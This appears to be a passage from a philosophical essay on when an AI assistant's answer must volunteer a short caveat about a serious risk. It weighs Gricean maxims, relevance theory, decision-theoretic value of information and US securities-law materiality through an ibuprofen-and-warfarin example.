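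Grice gave up the idea for two reasons. Too many exchanges, such as quarrels and letters, don't fit it well, and he felt that an irrelevant or obscure speaker mainly lets himself down, not his audience. The second reason is plausible for irrelevance and obscurity, since a rambling speaker loses his listeners, but much less plausible for omissions, which Grice did not mention here. If a passer-by doesn't mention a fallen power line, he loses nothing, but the driver may be electrocuted.

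Grice turned instead to rational self-interest. Anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, such as exchanging information and influencing other people, has an interest in taking part in conversations, and these are worthwhile only if people generally follow the maxims. He was uncertain whether he could establish this, and fairly sure that he couldn't until he understood relevance better.

Even if the argument works, it gives people a reason to want the practice to survive, but not a reason to follow it every time. The salesman who hides a recall benefits from his customers' trust, and one more omission will not destroy that trust. The argument also doesn't explain what is wrong with his silence, because the parent who bought the heater isn't complaining that the salesman was imprudent.

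### Does cooperating mean being helpful?

Davies (2000), in *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, argues that Grice used "cooperative" as a technical term and did not mean that speakers should be helpful. She calls the slide from his technical sense to the everyday one "cooperation drift". She describes a party in an English department where someone asks a newly appointed poet what sort of poetry he writes. "Name me six poets," he replies aggressively. The reply is unhelpful, but it clearly means that the question isn't worth answering because the person asking knows nothing about poetry. The listener works this out as Grice describes, by looking for a meaning that would give an apparently irrelevant reply a point.

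Davies finds that Grice returns to rationality throughout his philosophy but hardly uses the term "cooperation" outside the Cooperative Principle. She suggests that he saw cooperation as the result of applying reason to conversation. One of her examples of drift is an early project on talking to computers, in which a group of designers in 1996 used the maxims as a guide to making a system so explicit that its users would never need to ask it a question. Davies objects that Grice was explaining how people understand what speakers leave implicit, and that what seems clear to a speaker may not be clear to a listener.

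Davies is right that the word "cooperative" can't establish a duty to be helpful. She is less convincing when she defends Grice against Sperber and Wilson, who thought he expected more cooperation than speakers normally give. She replies that people uphold the maxims to a greater or lesser degree, so someone who answers a question rather ineffectively has not violated Quantity. But Grice described the vague reply "Somewhere in the South of France" as an infringement of the first maxim of Quantity, even though the speaker was saying as much as he knew. The listener has to notice that infringement to infer that the speaker knows no more.

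Davies also considers a moral reading of Grice. The philosopher Richard Grandy suggested that Grice's rational speakers would follow the Cooperative Principle on moral grounds, as a Kantian would, rather than because it was useful. Grice did later compare the maxims to moral commandments, but his point was that both depend on a single supreme principle, which keeps them from being a disconnected collection. In *Logic and Conversation* he had listed moral maxims separately from conversational ones. Davies accepts that morality may have played a role, but not that it was Grice's only motive. She adds that appealing to rationality doesn't settle how a speaker should choose between competing aims.

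### A principle that nobody can break

Sperber and Wilson offer even less of a basis for duties, because their communicative principle describes what speakers convey, not what they should do. They say people don't need to know the principle to communicate, just as they don't need to know the principles of genetics to reproduce. Speakers do not follow the principle and "could not violate it even if they wanted to". The 1995 postface revised the presumption of optimal relevance but kept the principle descriptive.

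Some of the book's vocabulary sounds normative, but it is compatible with a descriptive theory. The listener is "entitled to expect" a certain level of relevance, and at first has only the speaker's "guarantee" that he will get it. An anthropologist can report that a handshake seals a bargain in a particular market without telling anyone to keep their bargains. Sperber and Wilson similarly report that speakers give an assurance, and leave it to ethics whether giving a false one is wrong.

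Sperber and Wilson do distinguish speakers who try to be relevant and fail from speakers who don't try. Mary knows that Peter buys every novel by Iris Murdoch, so when she sees a new one in a bookshop she tells him. If he already knows about it, her remark is irrelevant to him, but she made it in good faith and the risk was reasonable. A politician who talks for hours only to delay a vote isn't trying to be relevant. They compare discovering this to discovering that your host hasn't bothered to check whether the food is edible.

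Saul (2002), in *What is said and psychological reality*, argued that relevance theorists who objected that Grice's notion of what a speaker says did not match anything psychologically real had misunderstood his aim. The objection fails, she replied, if Grice wanted a notion on which the speaker and the audience can both be wrong about what was said. On this reading, relevance theory could correctly explain how a user came to believe that ibuprofen was safe for them, and Grice's theory could still be the better guide to whether the answer justified that belief.

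In another paper of the same year, *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated*, Saul argued that Grice's notion of implicature is normative too. A speaker implicates something only if her audience must suppose she believes it in order to keep regarding her as cooperative. Saul imagines writing a reference for Fred, a poor philosopher and a petty thief. She mentions only his good typing and expects the philosophy department to infer that he is a poor candidate. But Fred is applying for a typing job. The letter gives his prospective employers exactly what they need, so she implicates nothing bad about him, even though she meant to.

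Saul's opposite case is Felix, an excellent philosopher whose letter writer wrongly believes he wants a typing job and praises only his typing and punctuality. A philosophy appointments committee reads the letter and concludes that he is a poor philosopher. Saul holds that the letter does not implicate this, because the writer had no idea that anyone could draw that conclusion from it. The omission still led the committee to a false belief. If the committee was entitled to expect a comment on his philosophy, the letter misled it by omission without implicating anything.

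Other philosophers differ slightly on what counts as a conversational implicature. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing letters in the age of Grice*, holds that the speaker must intend it, and that it counts even if the audience misses it, as long as she made her intention available. Márton and Bárány, in *Exhaustiveness, Normativity, and Communicative Responsibilities*, reply to Saul that she partly misunderstands how Grice's theory of speaker meaning relates to his normative account of implicature. The disagreement matters when it is unclear whether the speaker has any intentions.

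### From an expectation to a duty

Neither theory implies a duty unless we add a moral premise. One possible premise is that a speaker who invites reliance must not give an assurance they know to be false. Relevance theory identifies what the speaker is assuring the listener of. Together, the theory and the premise explain why we forgive Mary for her stale news about the novel but not the salesman for his silence about the recall.

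This premise is a problem because it makes the duty only as large as the assurance. If everyone knows that an adviser is careless, he assures them of very little and so owes them very little. He could even reduce his duties by becoming more careless, as long as he did so openly. We may accept this from a friend who is bad at giving directions, but not from a pharmacy.

Grice's example of the stranded car suggests a different premise, that a speaker who joins a shared task takes on its demands. He rejected this as a foundation for all conversation, but it can still apply to requests for advice, which fit it better than quarrels do. On this premise, a helper also shouldn't leave partway through the task. The ibuprofen answer includes instructions for taking the drug safely, so the assistant has already begun helping the user stay safe, and omitting the warfarin caveat is a little like leaving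 the car half repaired.

This implies, somewhat oddly, that giving a full answer can create more duties than giving a curt one, though a reply of just "ibuprofen" would not lead the user to think that anyone had dealt with safety. A more serious weakness is that a shared task can be narrow. The two people mending the car share an aim even if each plans to abandon the other afterwards, so joining in doesn't commit either of them to the other's welfare. People who disagree about the caveat can also disagree about what the task was, just as they can about the "accepted purpose" of the exchange.

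A speaker who knows more may also owe more to someone who depends on that knowledge. Suppose the passer-by has not spoken to the driver but sees him walking towards the fallen power line. The passer-by ought to shout. He has given no assurance and joined no task, and the driver expects nothing from him, so this duty does not come from the rules of conversation.

Knowledge alone doesn't create a duty to speak. A chess player who sees that her opponent is about to lose his queen may keep quiet. The passer-by's case is different because the driver needs the information to avoid a serious injury and a shout takes almost no effort. This premise also correctly implies that the assistant has no duty to warn the pharmacist, who already knows about the interaction and doesn't depend on the assistant for it. It covers the users who are least likely to expect a warning because they have never heard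 of drug interactions. However, it sets no obvious limit, since users also depend on the assistant for many of the other serious warnings on the ibuprofen label.

If the user has mentioned warfarin, each of these premises supports including the caveat. If the user hasn't mentioned any medication, arguments from reliance or a shared task depend on disputable claims about what assurance the answer gave or what the task was. The argument from superior knowledge doesn't depend on those claims, but it requires estimating how many readers are in danger and how badly they could be hurt.

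### Who is speaking when an AI system answers?

Both theories assume a speaker with intentions. For Grice, a speaker means something by intending her audience to believe it and to recognise that intention. For Sperber and Wilson, she intends to inform the audience and to make this intention plain to them. Gvoždiak (2026), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, points out that researchers who test language models on implicatures usually assume a human kind of rationality. He also cites a debate about whether models can perform speech acts, such as asserting or apologising. Some philosophers argue that they can't, and others that they may only be able to make assertions.

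One response is to treat the system as if it had intentions, as readers tend to do anyway. Gvoždiak reports that, according to the communication researchers Andrea Guzman and Seth Lewis, users recognise an AI system as a machine but often perceive it through human attributes such as its voice. The assumption is also useful, since a user could hardly make sense of "one or two tablets with food" without taking it as a reply to their question.

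Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, apply two standards to AI systems: truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts, and honesty, which is agreement with what the speaker believes. Earlier researchers had proposed using only truthfulness, to avoid having to say that AI systems have beliefs. Miehling and colleagues include honesty because other work had found internal states in language models that function as a type of belief. But when they tested how well models could interpret their standards, they left honesty out because it was too complex to evaluate. Recognising an honest omission would be harder still, because one would have to know whether the model represented the danger of combining ibuprofen with warfarin while answering a question about a sore back.

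Even if a system has something like beliefs, a user who bleeds after following its advice cannot usefully hold it to account. We could instead treat a company as the speaker, either the developer that trained the model or the deployer that offers it to the public. Companies have aims, can foresee types of harm, and can change the system. But nobody at the company wrote the answer or knows this user exists. If Bianchi is right that implicatures require an intention, the company can hardly have implicated anything about this user's tablets.

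The company is more like a sales manager who writes the words that an unwitting salesman repeats. The manager is responsible for what those words lead customers to believe, although he never meets the customers. The company can't compare itself to the telegraph clerk in one of Sperber and Wilson's examples, who has to transmit messages accurately but doesn't have to make them relevant, because a telegram has a sender who chose what to say. If the company disowns the content of an AI answer, nobody has vouched for it. Dividing responsibility between companies may be difficult, because a deployer that asks for short answers may not know which warnings the model will drop, and the developer may not know about the request.

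We could also base the duty on what readers can reasonably presume, whatever produced the words. This fits the definition of misleading by omission, which does not depend on motive. It also has some support in Grice. Saul notes that under one of Grice's shorter definitions, an implicature is whatever the audience must assume the speaker thinks, regardless of what the speaker actually thinks. But Grice's fuller definition also requires the speaker to think that the audience can work the implicature out, and a system with no beliefs could not meet that condition.

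A standard based on readers' presumptions can shift as readers learn. Gvoždiak criticizes studies that substitute language models for human participants for neglecting how people change their communication in response to the models. If assistants often leave out serious warnings, experienced users will stop assuming that no warning means no serious risk. The assistants would then mislead fewer people without having become any safer, and they would still mislead new users. The duty based on superior knowledge helps here because it doesn't weaken when people come to expect less.

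We can use readers' presumptions to work out what an answer should contain, but not who is at fault if it falls short. The company can be at fault, but we can't work out from its intentions what a particular answer should have contained. The two accounts work best together, with readers' reasonable presumptions setting the standard and the companies that invite people to rely on the system having to meet it. Treating the system as if it had intentions is still a good way to predict what readers will infer.

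### What a machine is able and willing to say

Sperber and Wilson had people in mind when they wrote the ability-and-preference clause, which they justified partly by the speaker's "right to be lazy or prudish". What these limits mean for an AI answer depends on who counts as the speaker:

| Speaker | Abilities | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The system, treated as if it had intentions | What the model can produce in reply to this question | Tendencies that come from training and instructions |
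| The developer or deployer | What the company could have made the system do | The company's aims, such as short answers or less legal risk |
| Whoever readers reasonably take it to be | What readers can reasonably suppose the system knows | Only those preferences that readers can recognise |

On any of these views, an AI system can't justify leaving something out to save itself effort, because writing another sentence takes it almost none. Reading that sentence still takes as much effort as ever, so sparing the reader becomes the main reason for leaving anything out.

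Whether forgetting excuses an omission may depend on who counts as the speaker. A model might correctly describe the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin when asked about the two together, but not mention it when someone on warfarin asks about a sore back. If the system is the speaker, we might say it forgot the caveat, as anyone might. A company can't so easily say it forgot, because it can test thousands of such questions in advance and correct the omissions it finds.

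A more genuine limit is that an assistant has little information about its reader. Gvoždiak argues that while language models can process more and more text, the context people normally share when they communicate is collapsing. A pharmacist may notice the prescription in a customer's hand, but an assistant has only what the user has typed and perhaps some record of earlier conversations.

But the assistant can still address a caveat to anyone who takes a blood thinner. Sperber and Wilson say a broadcast may similarly be addressed to whoever finds it relevant. The assistant can also ask whether the user takes any other medicines. Miehling and colleagues treat seeking clarification as part of being relevant, and say that training has instead encouraged models to answer no matter what. However, a user with a sore back would have to reply before getting any advice, which may be more trouble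 than reading one extra sentence.

Preferences are harder to defend than inabilities as reasons for leaving things out. Someone who would rather not talk about bleeding has feelings to protect, but it is hard to see what a language model's right to avoid the subject would protect. A company does have interests, but if it acts on them by having the assistant leave things out, it is in the same position as the manager who told his salesman not to mention recalls. Users also can make allowances only for preferences they know about.

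### Maxims written for AI systems

Some researchers have proposed conversational norms specifically for AI. In 2023 Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel considered what ideal conversation would be like in scientific discourse, democratic debate and creative storytelling. According to Miehling and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concluded that Grice's maxims can have general value when people and conversational agents cooperate, but that some maxims, particularly Quality, can depend heavily on context. How much a speaker should disclose presumably depends on context too, since a detective novelist can leave the murderer's name out of the first chapter, but a police officer should not leave it out of a report.

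Miehling and colleagues keep Grice's four categories, with some rewording, and add two maxims, benevolence and transparency. Under benevolence, a response should not be insensitive, rude or harmful, and should not go along with harmful or unethical requests. Under transparency, it should be open about the limits of the speaker's knowledge and abilities, and about any unwillingness to discuss a subject. Grice treated opting out as one way a speaker might fail to fulfil a maxim. The transparency maxim requires an unwilling speaker to opt out openly, which would rule out hidden instructions to avoid a topic.

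Neither new maxim clearly covers the warfarin caveat. Benevolence is mainly about offensive content and harmful requests, and the user with a sore back made an innocent request and received a true answer. Counting the bleeding as harm caused by the response would extend the maxim to every omitted warning. Transparency doesn't cover the caveat either if the system knows about the interaction and is willing to mention it. The caveat therefore comes under Quantity, which requires a "sufficient" amount of information, and Miehling and colleagues accept that this is partly subjective. They offer their maxims as a way to analyse conversations rather than as design goals, and don't claim that a good conversation must satisfy all of them.

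They also see a tension between transparency and natural conversation. Generic disclaimers such as "As an AI language model" remind users that they are talking to an AI, but can frustrate people who want a straight answer.

Miehling and colleagues accept that people and AI systems are not equal partners, but apply the same maxims to both because they think this makes conversation more natural and predictable. Researchers who studied Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had proposed an additional maxim of priority to reflect the difference in power. There is good reason to treat the two sides differently on disclosure, because a user who asks about back pain can hardly be at fault for not listing their medicines if they don't know that medicines matter.

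It may also be difficult to get a model to apply such maxims to its own answers. Miehling and colleagues asked three openly available models to judge whether responses in a sample of 1,000 conversations violated them. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to "mess with" a car's engine, and the assistant explained. One model marked this reply as off topic, although its stated reason was that the advice might be harmful. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may separate the maxims better.

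Gvoždiak would rather start from the Rational Speech Act framework, which treats communication as reasoning about probabilities. The speaker chooses words by weighing how much they will tell the listener against the effort of producing and interpreting them. The listener infers what the speaker meant by estimating how likely she would have been to choose those words for each possible meaning. The framework draws explicitly on Grice, but Gvoždiak considers it closer to relevance theory because it too replaces the maxims with a single principle. He thinks it suits language models because they also use probabilities rather than fixed rules.

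The framework can calculate what a rational speaker would say to achieve her goals, but someone has to decide what those goals should be. For example, a rational speaker whose goal is to sell heaters won't mention that they have been recalled.

A developer can state its goals by publishing rules for how its model should answer, and their wording would matter. A rule to provide whatever the user's request requires would resemble Grice's first maxim of Quantity, and people could disagree in the same way about what the user had requested. A rule to volunteer whatever would be worth the user's time to read would be closer to relevance theory. It would favour including the warfarin caveat for a user who takes the drug, whether or not safety was part of the request. By publishing either rule, the developer would also tell users what they may infer from the model's silence, and that assurance would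 be false if the model didn't follow the rule.

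## When must an answer include a short caveat about a serious risk?

The warfarin caveat from the ibuprofen example has 18 words: "Do not take it with a blood thinner such as warfarin, because the combination can cause serious bleeding." Most people can read it in about four and a half seconds. Under relevance theory, including it looks like an easy decision, because it takes so little effort to read and could keep someone out of hospital.

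Grice's maxims can support either including a caveat, so that the user is told enough, or omitting it, to spare most readers a sentence they don't need. The maxim "Be relevant" adds a question of timing. Grice gives the example of someone mixing the ingredients for a cake, who doesn't expect his helper to hand him an oven cloth, though he may want one later. A caveat about drug interactions is harder to leave until the user asks about safety, even if they asked only what to take. A cook can see when he needs the cloth, but a user who has never heard of drug interactions may close the conversation and swallow the tablets without knowing there was more to ask. If the answer is the last thing they read before acting, it has to include the warning. This argument addresses only the timing, and leaves open whether the risk is big enough to mention.

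### Beliefs and losses

In relevance theory, a positive cognitive effect is an improvement in what someone believes, not a measure of what they would lose by acting without the information. High stakes alone therefore don't give a caveat a large effect or make the theory favour including it. Imagine two medicines that interact with ibuprofen, one causing serious bleeding and the other an hour of hiccups. A warning about either would give the person taking it much the same new beliefs: ibuprofen interacts with my tablets, the result is unpleasant, and I should take something else. Each warning corrects one mistake and changes one plan, though only the warning about bleeding prevents a serious injury.

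The number of conclusions a user can draw from a fact is a poor guide to how much is at stake. A relevance theorist could reply that bleeding leads to more conclusions than hiccups do, such as that the user might end up in hospital or miss work. This is often true, because serious events tend to have many consequences. But a new bus timetable may lead a commuter to dozens of conclusions about his week, none of which matters as much as the single conclusion that a tablet could kill him.

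A better reply draws on the theory's own wording. Wilson and Sperber describe a relevant input as one that yields "conclusions that matter" to the person, and they say a positive cognitive effect must make a worthwhile difference. If a person's health is part of what makes a conclusion worthwhile, the theory already accounts for the stakes. Wilson and Sperber also allow for other positive effects, such as improvements in memory or imagination. But their examples of how a conclusion can matter are all improvements in knowledge: answering a question, settling a doubt, confirming a suspicion, correcting a mistaken impression.

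"Matter to him" is also ambiguous. It can refer to what a person cares about or to what affects his interests. A user may care more about the history of ibuprofen than about a risk he assumes doesn't apply to him, and an anxious user may care about every side effect, however rare. Only the second reading reflects how serious a risk is, but it requires a way to compare one loss with another, which Wilson and Sperber don't provide.

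Robert van Rooy's *Relevance of Communicative acts* draws a similar distinction formally. In an inquiry, people only want to know what is true, and a fact is relevant to the extent that it reduces their uncertainty. Van Rooy measures uncertainty by entropy, which is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible answers, where *p* is the probability of each. Suppose a user on warfarin thinks there is a 95% chance that ibuprofen is safe for them. Their uncertainty is about 0.29 bits, and a flat warning that it is unsafe removes it. If they also wonder whether the factory packed the tablets on a Tuesday or a Wednesday, and think the two equally likely, that uncertainty is 1 bit. By this measure, learning the packing day is more than three times as relevant as the warning.

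For people who have to decide what to do, Van Rooy instead measures how useful the information is to their decision. He cites a result by Bernardo that, under some natural conditions, the expected reduction in uncertainty is a special case of this usefulness, where the only goal is to find out what is true.

### Valuing information by the choices it changes

Van Rooy (2003) argues in *Questioning to resolve decision problems* that people ask questions because the answers help them choose what to do. In an example he borrows, Jill is about to step off a plane when the flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is. She says "Helsinki," and the attendant is satisfied. If she gives the same answer to a taxi driver while getting out of his cab in Helsinki, he will think she is lost. Similarly, "ibuprofen" may be enough of an answer for one person with a sore back but not for another who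 asks the same question.

To make this precise, van Rooy describes a decision by the actions available, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and how good each action would be in each state. The expected utility of an action is its average result, weighted by those probabilities. The person initially prefers the action with the highest expected utility. Van Rooy then considers two ways of valuing a new piece of information:

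- The value of sample information is how much better the best action is than the one the person had been going to take, judging both in the light of the new information.
- The utility value is how much better off the person expects to be after learning it than before.

The next table uses van Rooy's example, with three equally likely states and three actions. The last two columns follow from his definitions and give the value of learning that a particular state is true.

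| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Value of sample information | Utility value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 4 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| *v* | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| *w* | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |

Without further information, the person chooses Action 2, which has the highest average payoff. Learning that the state is *u* works like a warning, because Action 2 would then lose 2 and Action 1 would gain 4. The value of sample information is the difference, 6. Learning that the state is *v* is good news, but its value of sample information is zero because it doesn't change the choice.

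The utility values reverse this ranking, with 4 for the good news and only 1 for the warning, because good news raises the person's expectations more. Van Rooy introduced the utility value because information that strengthens a choice also seems relevant. He shows that the utility value and the value of sample information always agree on average over all the answers to a question, as they do here. But an assistant has to decide whether to include one particular fact, and for a single fact the two can differ. The value of sample information is the better measure for a warning. By its utility value, the warfarin caveat might be worth nothing or less, since the user learns from it that the tablets they were counting on are unsuitable.

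Van Rooy also says that information completely settles a decision when one action is at least as good as every other in all the states that remain possible. The 18-word caveat doesn't quite do this. A user on warfarin learns not to take ibuprofen but still has a sore back, and may take another unsuitable painkiller. Adding "take paracetamol instead" would come closer to settling the decision.

### Predicting what the listener will do

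In *On Relevance Scale Approaches*, the linguist Anton Benz objects to speakers choosing answers simply by how relevant such measures rate them. In one of his examples, someone in Amsterdam wants an Italian newspaper during a strike. She thinks the station is slightly more likely to have one than the Palace. The person she asks knows only that the Palace has received British newspapers, which is no evidence about Italian ones. He could truthfully say that the Palace has received foreign newspapers. Because this would raise her hopes and send her there, it scores highest on both of van Rooy's measures of relevance. But it clearly misleads her by omitting that the newspapers are British, which would have stopped her from drawing the wrong conclusion.

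The measures go wrong because they use what the listener believes after hearing the answer and ignore what else the speaker knows. Benz argues that the speaker should first decide which action is best for the listener, given everything he knows, then predict what she would do after each possible answer, and choose one that leads her to the best action. Benz assumes that the speaker and listener cooperate fully and that the speaker knows everything the listener knows. But an assistant usually doesn't know what tablets the user takes, so it has to consider what different readers would do.

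Benz also finds a problem with inferring things from silence. In Grice's petrol example, the driver concludes that the garage is open because the passer-by doesn't say it is closed. But the passer-by doesn't say it is open either, so the driver could just as well conclude that it is closed. Likewise, the assistant that recommends ibuprofen says neither that it is safe with the user's tablets nor that it isn't.

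According to Benz, the listener can use a measure of relevance to draw the right conclusion only once she knows what the speaker has said. This makes sense for advice. After the passer-by mentions the garage, the driver plans to go there. News that it is closed would change his plan, but news that it is open would not, so he can treat silence as evidence that he has no reason to change it. A user can reason the same way once the assistant has recommended ibuprofen.

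Unlike leaving out a serious risk, leaving out an equally good alternative needn't mislead the reader. Benz imagines a shopping centre with two supermarkets that sell Argentine wine. If the information desk mentions only one, the customer shouldn't conclude that the other has none. Similarly, an answer that recommends ibuprofen to a healthy adult can leave out paracetamol without implying that paracetamol wouldn't work.

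### A worked example

We can estimate the value of the warfarin caveat by working backwards from what readers would do. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from a study of people who ask AI assistants about painkillers.

- People read four words a second and value their time at $30 an hour, so reading the caveat costs them 3.75 cents, or about 4 cents.
- 2% of the people who ask take a blood thinner.
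- The caveat would stop a third of these from taking ibuprofen. The others already know about the interaction or would ignore the warning.
- Of those it stops, 1 in 200 would otherwise have come to serious harm.
- The harm is equivalent to a loss of $20,000.

For someone the caveat stops, taking ibuprofen would have meant an expected loss of $20,000 ÷ 200 = $100. If paracetamol works about as well for them, the caveat is worth $100. It stops only a third of those on a blood thinner, so it is worth about $33 to a user who the assistant knows takes one. If the assistant knows nothing about the user's medicines, the caveat is worth 2% of that:

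0.02 × 1/3 × 1/200 × $20,000 ≈ $0.67

| User | Sentence | Benefit | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions warfarin | Specific caveat | $33 | 4 cents |
| Mentions no medication | Specific caveat | 67 cents | 4 cents |
| Pharmacist with the interaction in mind | Specific caveat | Nothing | 4 cents |
| Mentions no medication | "I am not a doctor" | Nothing, if it changes nobody's choice | 1 cent |

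The caveat breaks even when about 1 asker in 900 takes a blood thinner. Even if all four figures used to calculate the 67 cents were twice as high as they should be, the caveat would still be worth slightly more than it costs.

The generic disclaimer is so short that it would justify its reading time if it led about 1 in 190 of the users on blood thinners to check first and avoid ibuprofen, which is possible. But even then it would be worth about a cent, so it is a poor substitute for a sentence worth 67 cents.

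The same method can help with wording. The last seven words of the caveat, "because the combination can cause serious bleeding", take about 1.5 cents' worth of the user's time. They are worth including if giving the reason persuades even one more in every hundred users on blood thinners to avoid ibuprofen.

The calculation leaves out one possible harm. Grice warned that surplus information can mislead, and the caveat might scare off people who could safely take ibuprofen. If going without relief is as bad for each of them as losing $10, the caveat stops being worthwhile once it puts off more than about 1 in 16 of the users who don't take a blood thinner. That seems unlikely if the caveat names blood thinners, but more likely if it is vague, such as "this drug can be dangerous".

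Some people will object to putting a price on bleeding, but the trade can also be stated without money. On these figures, the caveat prevents one case of serious harm for every 30,000 people who read it, and reading it takes them 37.5 hours in total. Few people would think a working week, spread over 30,000 readers, is too much time to prevent one serious bleed. This assumes that a benefit to one person can outweigh small burdens on many others, which is a moral assumption and not part of either theory of communication.

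The figures could easily be wrong, but someone could check how many of the people who ask take a blood thinner and how many would heed a warning. A disagreement about the purpose of the question is harder to settle.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

The next table compares the verdicts on the four versions of the ibuprofen example. Decision theory here means valuing information by the choices it improves.

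| Version | Grice's maxims | Relevance theory | Decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| User mentions warfarin | Include the caveat | Include it | Include it |
| User mentions no medication | Include it if the purpose is safe relief, but not if it is only the name of a painkiller | Probably include it, but no rule for weighing some readers against others | Include it, on the illustrative figures |
| User is a pharmacist | Leave it out, unless they want wording for patients | Leave it out, unless they may take the tablets and not think of the interaction | Leave it out, unless it would change what they do |
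| Answer says only "I am not a doctor" | Not enough, because the assistant still seems to be cooperating fully | Not enough, because it has hardly any effect | Not enough, because it hardly changes what anyone does |

When the assistant knows enough about the user, all three accounts agree on whether to include the caveat. If a user on warfarin doesn't know about the interaction, the caveat would correct a false belief, serve a purpose that the answer otherwise fails to serve, and improve the user's choice. It would do none of these for a pharmacist who already has the interaction in mind, so no account gives a reason to include it.

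The theories disagree about whether an answer must include the caveat when the user mentions no medication. Only decision theory can combine the caveat's effects on different readers, and someone must first supply the probabilities and losses.

The hiccups example shows the difference between relevance theory and decision theory more clearly. Suppose the other medicine always causes an hour of hiccups when combined with ibuprofen, and that people would pay $5 to avoid this. If 2% of users take that medicine and a warning stops a third of them from combining the two, the warning is worth about 3.3 cents per reader, slightly less than the cost of an 18-word sentence. An assistant should therefore leave it out unless the user has mentioned the medicine, which raises the warning's value to about $1.67. Relevance theory can't easily explain why an assistant should warn about the bleeding but not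 the hiccups, since both warnings change the reader's beliefs in much the same way.

Decision theory can show that a caveat is worth including, but not that a listener is entitled to take its absence to mean there is no danger. For that, we still need the other two accounts, which describe what listeners can expect of speakers. A user who has never heard of drug interactions can't estimate the value of a warning about them. Omitting the warning is still misleading, because the user can reasonably expect an adviser who knows about a serious danger to mention it in a sentence.

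### Asking the user instead

The assistant could also ask, "Do you take a blood thinner?" Van Rooy values a question by averaging the value of its possible answers, weighted by how likely they are. A question is worth nothing if no answer would change what the person does. On the figures above, 2% of users would say yes, and the warning that followed would be worth $33 to each of them. The other 98% would say no and take ibuprofen as planned. The average is 67 cents, the same as the value of the caveat.

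But asking the question costs more. If reading it, typing a reply and waiting take 20 seconds, that time costs about 17 cents, compared with 4 cents for the caveat. To make up the difference, the exchange would have to stop about 40% of users on blood thinners instead of a third. It might well, because someone who has just typed "warfarin" is unlikely to skim past a reply about warfarin. But some users won't reply, and some don't know that one of their tablets is a blood thinner.

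Asking the user a question is clearly better than adding a caveat when no short caveat could cover the possible answers. If a user asks what painkiller they can take with their tablets and doesn't say which tablets, the assistant can't give a useful recommendation until it knows. Asking more broadly about other medicines could also reveal several interactions at once.

For the user with a sore back, a conditional sentence serves most of the same purpose: "If you take a blood thinner such as warfarin, take paracetamol instead." Readers can tell whether it applies to them, so they don't have to wait for an answer. The sentence is shorter than the original caveat, though it leaves out the reason.

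### How American securities law handles omissions

Companies face a similar problem when they ask shareholders to vote. American rules forbid them to leave out a "material" fact if the omission would make their statement misleading, so courts have to decide which facts are material. The standard definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976).

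TSC recommended that its shareholders approve selling its assets to National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC's shares. One shareholder complained that TSC's statement left out important facts, including that National's president was chairman of TSC's board. A lower court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold was too low, because managers afraid of being sued might bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

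The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information, but it doesn't have to change the vote. This makes the legal test broader than the value of sample information, which is zero unless the choice changes. TSC's statement had already disclosed National's 34% stake and that five of the ten directors were its nominees. The Court therefore refused to treat the missing detail about the chairman as so obviously important that a trial was unnecessary. Similarly, the warfarin caveat adds less to an answer that already tells users to check with a pharmacist if they take other medicines.

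*Basic v. Levinson* (1988), reproduced on FindLaw, concerned a company that had denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. Shareholders who had sold their shares before the merger sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how probable it is, balanced against how large its consequences would be. The calculation for the caveat weighs the same two factors using numbers. The Court also rejected a rule that merger talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure, reasoning that a rule that makes one fact always decisive will cover either too much or too little.

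Basic's side argued that early news of merger talks could mislead investors by making them too optimistic. The Court replied that Congress had chosen disclosure over "paternalistic withholding of accurate information", and quoted another judge's remark that the argument treated investors as "nitwits". An assistant that leaves out the caveat to avoid alarming people is open to much the same criticism.

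The comparison is weaker in other respects. A merger affects all of a company's shareholders, but ibuprofen is dangerous only for some of the people who ask about back pain. A reasonable reader who takes no blood thinner wouldn't consider the caveat important. And a harm that the caveat prevents for 1 reader in 30,000 may be too improbable to count as material, however serious it is. Under the legal test, a fact that is unlikely to matter to a given reader doesn't become material because it takes only four seconds to disclose. The test would give the right result for the caveat only if the reasonable reader were assumed to take a blood thinner.

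A fact can also be material even if no one has a duty to disclose it. The Los Angeles Times (1988) pointed to a footnote in *Basic* that reads "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". The footnote treats "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence, and a lawyer for the securities regulator took this to mean companies could always safely say it. But the appeals court in the same case had held that anything a company chooses to say must not be "so incomplete as to mislead". Declining to advise on medicines would be an assistant's equivalent of "no comment", but an assistant that recommends ibuprofen and gives a dose has chosen to speak, so the appeals court's standard would apply to its answer.

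## What happens when caveats accumulate?

The ibuprofen label lists 26 circumstances that call for caution, not counting pregnancy, childhood and overdose. Giving each one as many words as the warfarin caveat would add 468 words to a three-sentence answer. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the warfarin caveat costs each reader 4 cents of time and is worth 67 cents, but those figures assume it is the only caveat. When an answer has many caveats, readers may start to skip them or draw false conclusions from them, and either can do more harm than the time lost to reading.

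### Reading time

Reading all 26 caveats at four words a second would take almost two minutes, or about 98 cents' worth of time. The warfarin caveat is worth less than that, so the full list is worth reading only if the other 25 make up the difference.

Each caveat adds four and a half seconds of reading time, whether it is the first or the tenth. By that measure, a caveat worth reading by itself is still worth reading after nine others, unless they have already made the same point. But processing effort may grow faster than reading time, because a tired reader has to concentrate harder to work out whether the tenth caveat applies to them, and many readers will stop trying before they reach it.

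### Warnings that clinicians override

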